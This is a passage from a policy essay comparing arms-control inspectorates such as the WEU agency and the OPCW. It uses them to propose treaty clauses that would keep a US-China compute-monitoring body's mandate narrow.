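Others sometimes wanted to use the agency for something new. In December 1969 the WEU Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked the agency for a full report on arms exports and their effects on peace. In a draft reply the following February, Britain said that the agency had no authority to list all exports unless the governments amended its protocols. In this case the fixed list and the narrow legal text were a barrier to widening the agency's mandate, and governments were willing to use them.

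The agency's original purpose faded as West Germany became a trusted ally. In 1981 British officials wanted less frequent inspections to save money, but France and Italy would not agree. Three years later, in Western European Union's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984), ministers from all the member states described the control functions as "for the most part, superfluous" and used their power to change the list. They decided to reduce the remaining limits on conventional weapons substantially by 1 January 1985 and end them a year later, while keeping the checks on atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

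As the old work disappeared, the ministers also wanted people in the same institutions to study disarmament and defence and to promote cooperation on armaments, without more staff or budget. Dumoulin (2009), in *The subsidiary bodies of WEU*, writes that the members abolished the agency in April 1985, but adds in a note that it survived with severely reduced powers to comply with the treaty. The surviving agency shared its management with a new agency for studying arms control.

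The agency's remaining checks were minor. *Arms control* (Uyttendaele, 1991), a report for the WEU Assembly's defence committee, quotes the agency's account of its work in 1990. That year the agency exercised no control over atomic or biological weapons and made four checks at chemical plants, where it found nothing forbidden. The committee wanted the agency to lend its chemical expertise to the UN for inspections in Iraq, but the UN created its own special commission. After 1997 the OPCW could inspect chemical plants in the same West European countries.

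The treaty behind the agency stayed in force for more than 25 years after the agency had lost most of its work. It had a minimum term of fifty years, after which a member could leave with a year's notice. UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union* (1954) shows that members gave notice on 30 June 2010 and that their withdrawals took effect on 30 June 2011.

The agency's mandate had a mixed record of lasting. It checked conventional weapons for about thirty years without a change of purpose, but it never controlled French nuclear weapons because France, its most determined member, had put them beyond its reach. It lost the conventional task because the danger that had prompted it disappeared, which is perhaps the best reason for an inspectorate to close.

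### The four bodies compared

| | OPCW | Test-ban organisation | ABACC | WEU agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written task | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons and compliance with the ban | Detect nuclear explosions | Account for nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina | Check West Germany's promises and members' stocks of listed weapons |
| In operation | Since 1997 | Since 1996, provisionally | Since 1991 | From the mid-1950s; most checks ended by 1986 |
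| What pressed on it | Attacks in Syria; Russian vetoes of a separate investigation | The 2004 tsunami | Outside demands for wider nuclear inspections | French and British resistance; later, trust in West Germany |
| What changed | Staff may name those who use chemical weapons | Tsunami centres and scientists receive its data | Task unchanged; suppliers give its checks more weight | Conventional checks ended; study work began beside it |
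| Procedure | Vote of 82 to 24 in 2018, without an amendment | Decision by the Preparatory Commission, then agreements with each tsunami centre | None for the task; suppliers changed their own rules in 2011 | Unanimous decision in 1984 under the existing protocol |
| Cost | Deeper division among members | Apparently small | None apparent | Loss of most of its work |

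## Rules meant to keep the mandate narrow

Britain could turn down the WEU Assembly's request for a report on arms exports because the agency's founding text did not cover them. The drafters of a compute treaty could give its members similar grounds for refusal. The legal, financial and technical measures available to them all make widening the mandate slower or easier to notice, but most work only if some member is willing to object.

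### Tasks and votes

A closed list names a body's tasks and excludes everything else. International law already treats organisations roughly this way. The leading case is ICJ (1996), in which the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal, given their effects on health. The Court held that the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution let the WHO deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was legal. Legality was therefore outside the WHO's work, and the Court declined to answer the question.

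The ICJ based this on the "principle of speciality", under which states have general powers but an organisation has only the powers that states give it for a purpose. The WHO's members had approved the request by the required majority, but the Court held that a correct vote cannot make an act valid if it exceeds the organisation's powers. By the same reasoning, the members of a compute monitor could not authorise it to test models just by taking a vote.

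The opinion also shows how an organisation can come to do more than its list of functions states. It has implied powers to do whatever is essential to its duties, and its members' later practice can change what the treaty means if that practice establishes their agreement. The Court found no such practice at the WHO, and one contested resolution was not enough to establish it. A government that wants to keep a list narrow therefore has to object early and keep objecting. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a law article on the case, describes sharp differences between governments over how strictly to read such lists.

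Some lists of an agency's functions include a clause that allows more to be added. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the inspectorate's staff must also carry out any functions that the members delegate to them. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It goes further, allowing the agency's own activities to modify the range of "dangerous AI activities" that the treaty covers and letting the Director-General create new technical divisions. This suits a treaty meant to block every route to superintelligence, but it leaves the agency's mandate open-ended.

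A list also needs someone to interpret it. The IAEA Statute sends unresolved disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another method. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let a court decide what inspectors may do in its data centres. A compute treaty could instead bar the monitor from starting a new kind of work while either government disputes it.

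Voting rules can let members adjust a body's existing controls while requiring a different procedure to give it new tasks. The best model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled by the treaty. They must try for consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect after six months. Adding a new chemical requires the separate amendment procedure.

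Members have used the faster route to change as little as a single number. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. Members of a compute-monitoring body could change a compute threshold in much the same way.

| Treaty | Changing a number or technical rule | Changing the treaty itself |
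|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | Separate amendment procedure |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Approved if the council recommends it and nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise two-thirds of those voting | Fails if one member votes against |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Majority of the council | Acceptance by every party |

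The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes is slow. The deadlines in its *Article XV Amendments* add up to 420 days even if nobody objects. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a cap would be more than three times too high by then. Members first changed the treaty's list of chemicals in November 2019, 22 years after the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's head, quoted in China Daily. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands had submitted one of the two proposals thirteen months earlier.

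The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention excluded the rules on challenge inspections and parts of the confidentiality rules from the procedure for technical changes, so nobody can weaken a host's protections by calling the change technical. A compute treaty could protect its rules on managed access in the same way. One weakness of the convention's procedure is that if members disagree about whether a proposal is technical, two-thirds of those voting can decide that it is, and the same two-thirds can then approve it.

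Requiring different majorities for different decisions is useless in a body with two members, because a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both take two votes. The important rule is the one for disagreements. The treaty could let a new threshold take effect unless both governments reject it, but require both to approve a new task.

### Money, dates and staff

A budget tied to the task leaves no money for anything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a separate budget chapter for verification, so members can see what inspections cost and more easily notice if funds are diverted. The separate chapter does not stop a manager from giving inspectors other work.

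A funding formula would be stricter. If a monitor received $60 million a year plus $500,000 for each site it had to check, it would have $100 million with 80 sites and $140 million with 160. Its income would grow with its original work, while adding an incident register would bring in no extra money. The treaty would also have to ban gifts for other purposes and return any savings to the members. Otherwise, if better sensors halved the cost of checking a site, the staff could spend the difference on something new. A formula can also leave the original task short of money, for example if hidden training runs became harder to find while the number of sites stayed the same.

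A treaty can set dates by which members must reconsider the body. An expiry date closes the body unless members renew it, while a review only requires them to discuss it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is reviewed every five years by default. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a review every three years but has no expiry date.

Expiry dates help end obsolete work, but they also give opponents regular chances to end useful work. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, a body that needs renewal every year has a 35% chance of lasting a decade, compared with 81% for one that needs it every five years. The Syrian investigation and the UN's sanctions panels closed because Russia could veto their renewal. Reviews put the body at less risk but make it harder to keep the mandate narrow, because delegates who meet to discuss new technology may well propose new tasks.

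Expiry dates can also be postponed. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years in total, under a rule that dates from 1999 (OPCW, 2003). Its head had a temporary power to keep some staff longer. OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) set that power to expire in April 2012 and called it a "one-time measure". In 2011 the members moved the date to April 2016, still calling it a "one-time measure" (OPCW).

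The argument for limiting staff terms is that officials who cannot make a career in an organisation gain less from its growth. The OPCW's limit applies to nearly all professional staff except those in language services, and its Director-General can serve at most two four-year terms. These limits also mean that the organisation loses experienced people. OPCW (2023) reports that by 2023 the members acknowledged that the policy might limit how well the staff could carry out their mandate. The members let the Director-General extend up to ten people's contracts, a year at a time, for at most three years.

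OPCW delegations could not at first agree on rehiring former staff. OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) explains that some feared rehiring would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Under the compromise recorded in OPCW (2025), up to 20 former employees at a time may hold posts for a second seven-year term, normally after a break of at least three years. The Executive Council will review the arrangement in 2027.

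Limited terms have been hard to sustain, and there is little evidence that they keep a mandate narrow. Governments wanted the OPCW to name the users of chemical weapons, and they gave it that power while its seven-year rule was in force. Turnover can even make a mandate easier to widen. If 200 professionals may each stay for at most seven years, at least 29 posts a year fall vacant on average. A director who wanted to hire model testers could fill half the posts with them in three and a half years without dismissing anyone.

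### Data and equipment

Limits on data are meant to keep a body from becoming useful for other purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the organisation require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Under the same annex, inspectors must take as little confidential material as possible away from a site, and only colleagues who need it may see it. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance (Chemical Weapons Convention). Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave (OPCW 2015).

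These rules depend on how the task is defined. If members widened a compute monitor's mandate to cover finished models, information about customers could then count as necessary. The treaty could prevent this by listing the permitted records, such as chip numbers, chip-hours and the size of each declared run, and by setting a date for deleting each type. It could also forbid members to use old records for a task they added later. None of these rules can erase what an inspector remembers or recover a copy that a government has already made.

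Equipment can enforce a limit more reliably than a promise can. A sensor might run a fixed program and report only one result, such as whether a site's power use matches its declared work. Engineers from both countries would inspect it before sealing it. Making it report anything else would require opening or replacing it, which both sides would notice. The sensor at the gate of the Soviet missile factory worked on this principle.

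But the most informative AI checks are hard to confine to one question. Baker and colleagues point out that very different AI rules pose much the same verification problem of identifying the models, data and code that someone used. Their examples include safety tests, limits on military models and rules that promote truthful answers. A system built to confirm a training run in detail could therefore perform many of the checks needed to police what a model tells its users.

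In the scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues, the devices in ordinary data centres would have a narrow purpose, but the jointly verified data centre would run whatever private computations the parties approved. The parties could require both governments to sign each program before it ran there. This would stop either government from adding a question alone, but the two could still quickly add one if they agreed. A monitor that used only power meters would be harder to repurpose, but it would miss more hidden training.

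### Separate bodies and the right to leave

Members could also agree to give every new task to a different organisation. Nuclear diplomacy partly works this way. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the treaty creating the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons are separate agreements. A dispute over one does not automatically reopen the others, and each can have the members it needs.

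A narrow mandate is vulnerable because governments like to give new tasks to existing organisations, as they did when they gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections to the IAEA. A compute treaty would need to forbid the monitor from accepting tasks under other agreements. Separate bodies also cost more, and data centres might have to host several teams of inspectors. Governments would be tempted to let the teams share records, which would undo much of the separation.

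A right to withdraw protects a member that the others outvote. Under the IAEA Statute, a member that does not accept an amendment may leave at any time by giving written notice. The threat of leaving restrains the majority only if the body needs that member. If China left a compute monitor, the United States would lose most of its reason to stay, but few governments would change their plans to keep a country with no large data centres. A state could also withdraw to conceal a violation, such as a hidden training run, while claiming to object to a new task.

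A milder rule would let a member refuse the new task and remain bound by the old one, as states do when they decline the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The harsh exit terms in the MIRI draft discourage cheating, but they leave a state that objects to a wider mandate with no practical way to avoid it.

### A task clause and three requests

Suppose that the United States and China set up a register of large training runs, and that the central article of their treaty reads as follows:

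1. The Monitor's only task is to verify that the Members declare every training run of at least *T* operations on covered chips. A training run is any computation that changes a model's weights, together with any that produces trial answers or data for that run.
2. The Monitor may collect, keep and report only what this task requires. It may not accept work under another agreement.
3. *T* is 10²⁶ at first. Once a year the Director may propose a new value between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹. It takes effect after 60 days unless both Members object.
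4. The Members may change counting rules and methods by joint decision. Any other change is an amendment, which both must ratify.
5. If a Member objects that a new kind of work falls outside the task, the Monitor may not begin it until both Members agree.

Paragraph 5 applies only to new kinds of work, because otherwise an accused government could stop an ordinary inspection by objecting to it. Even so, a government could use the paragraph to delay a new method of catching evasion. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would reach 10²⁹, the upper limit of the range in paragraph 3, in a little over four years.

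Suppose a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces a surprisingly capable model, and the United States wants to lower the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. If the Director proposes the change and only China objects, it takes effect. China accepted this possibility when it agreed to the range. Monitoring would become harder, because the smallest run that counts would take a tenth of the time on the same chips. Inspectors would have to visit ten times as often to have the same chance of arriving during a run, so the budget formula would need to account for the threshold as well as the number of sites.

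A second tenfold cut would fall outside the range and need an amendment. If China refused, the United States could offer to exchange voluntary notices of smaller runs, or rely on its intelligence agencies. It might also try to get the effect of a cut through the counting rules. If the members counted the operations that an older model had used to write training data, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ might be counted as 1.2 × 10²⁵. Paragraph 4 therefore requires both governments to approve a new counting rule.

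The next request is to monitor the use of finished models. This is outside the monitor's task because answering a customer's question does not change a model's weights. The United States might argue that companies later train new models on those answers. Paragraph 1 would cover some of the computation used to produce them, but only if the operator had produced the answers for that training run. China could object under paragraph 5, which would prevent the monitor from starting.

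The monitor would still hold some of the relevant information, because its accounts of chip time would show how many hours each site had spent serving customers. Paragraph 2 lets it keep this figure to check its accounts but not report it separately. If refused, the United States could regulate use at home and seek a second agreement with China. It might also press American staff to pass on the figures, which would breach the treaty and be hard to detect.

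A register of AI incidents fails too, since a list of accidents and attacks does not help verify the size of a training run. The temptation to keep one would be greater, because the work looks harmless and the staff would already be reading news about AI companies. They might start a list for their own reference and then send it to both governments. This could eventually lead to requests for inspectors to investigate the incidents, which would mean judging how models behave.

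| Request | Route | If only one government wants it | Likely response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower *T* from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Director's proposal | Passes | If the Director will not propose it, voluntary notices and intelligence |
| Monitor the use of finished models | Amendment | Fails | National rules, a second agreement or pressure on staff |
| Keep a register of AI incidents | Amendment | Fails | Use of a separate incident channel |

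Keeping the incident register would be the easiest task to place elsewhere. If the incident channel the two presidents agreed on starts operating, it could keep the register without giving anyone access to data centres.

No clause could stop the two governments if both wanted any of these changes. They could ratify an amendment, or tell the monitor to do the work and not object. The article would mainly protect each government from the other and from an ambitious director.

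### Objections to a narrow body

A narrow body may become irrelevant if small training runs or heavy use of existing models start to produce dangerous systems. Adjusting the compute threshold would help only while the size of a run still helped predict how dangerous the resulting system would be. After that, defenders of a narrow mandate would have to accept that the monitor should close and another body should take over.

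Closing the body would mean losing trained inspectors and trusted equipment, which take years to assemble. The IAEA was valuable in 1968 partly because it already existed. The treaty could reduce the loss by letting a successor hire the staff and reuse the equipment once both governments had approved a new mandate. The governments would then have to decide openly what the new inspectors could do, though perhaps during a crisis.

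Others fear that even a modest monitor could lead to mass surveillance. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They call for safeguards such as technology that protects confidential data and careful limits on network taps and sensors. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the equipment. Verification would apply only to large projects, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical.

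A high threshold is probably the most useful of these rules for ordinary people, because it keeps inspectors away from universities, small companies and home computers. A cap would protect them less as its threshold fell. Joint approval also gives them less protection. It stops the United States and China from misusing the system against each other, but the two could still agree to watch a third country or their own citizens. Requiring more states to approve new programs for the equipment would make such an agreement harder to reach, but it would also make legitimate changes harder.

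States other than the United States and China have a different complaint. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, observes that Britain and the United States can already test leading models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. A private register shared by the United States and China would give the rest even less assurance, and they might reasonably refuse to open their own data centres to support it.

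A separate agreement could offer poorer countries something in return. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared purpose, as well as transfers of chips or knowledge about risks if the giver can tolerate possible misuse. A fund for computing power could therefore start without new inspection technology, and it could be separate from the monitoring body. But powerful states might get their inspections and then neglect the fund. Requiring both agreements to take effect at the same time for each new member would give poorer countries some protection at the start, though it would not guarantee the money in later years.

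Some would prefer a broad body from the start, partly because early arrangements tend to last. Accascina argues that once companies and their host governments have made bilateral deals, extending those deals will be easier than building a multilateral alternative. A broad body also lets governments trade concessions, and it can respond to a new danger without years of negotiation. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence may require a broad mandate.

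But a broad body needs agreement on far more questions, and the United States has rejected anything that resembles global control of AI. Accascina's own proposal starts with a small UN unit to evaluate models, built from existing resources, with companies taking part voluntarily. Governments could start this unit and a compute monitor, which would count operations, without merging them. If companies didn't cooperate with the unit, the compute register could continue, whereas in a single organisation a dispute over one model's test results could lead to inspectors losing access to the chips.
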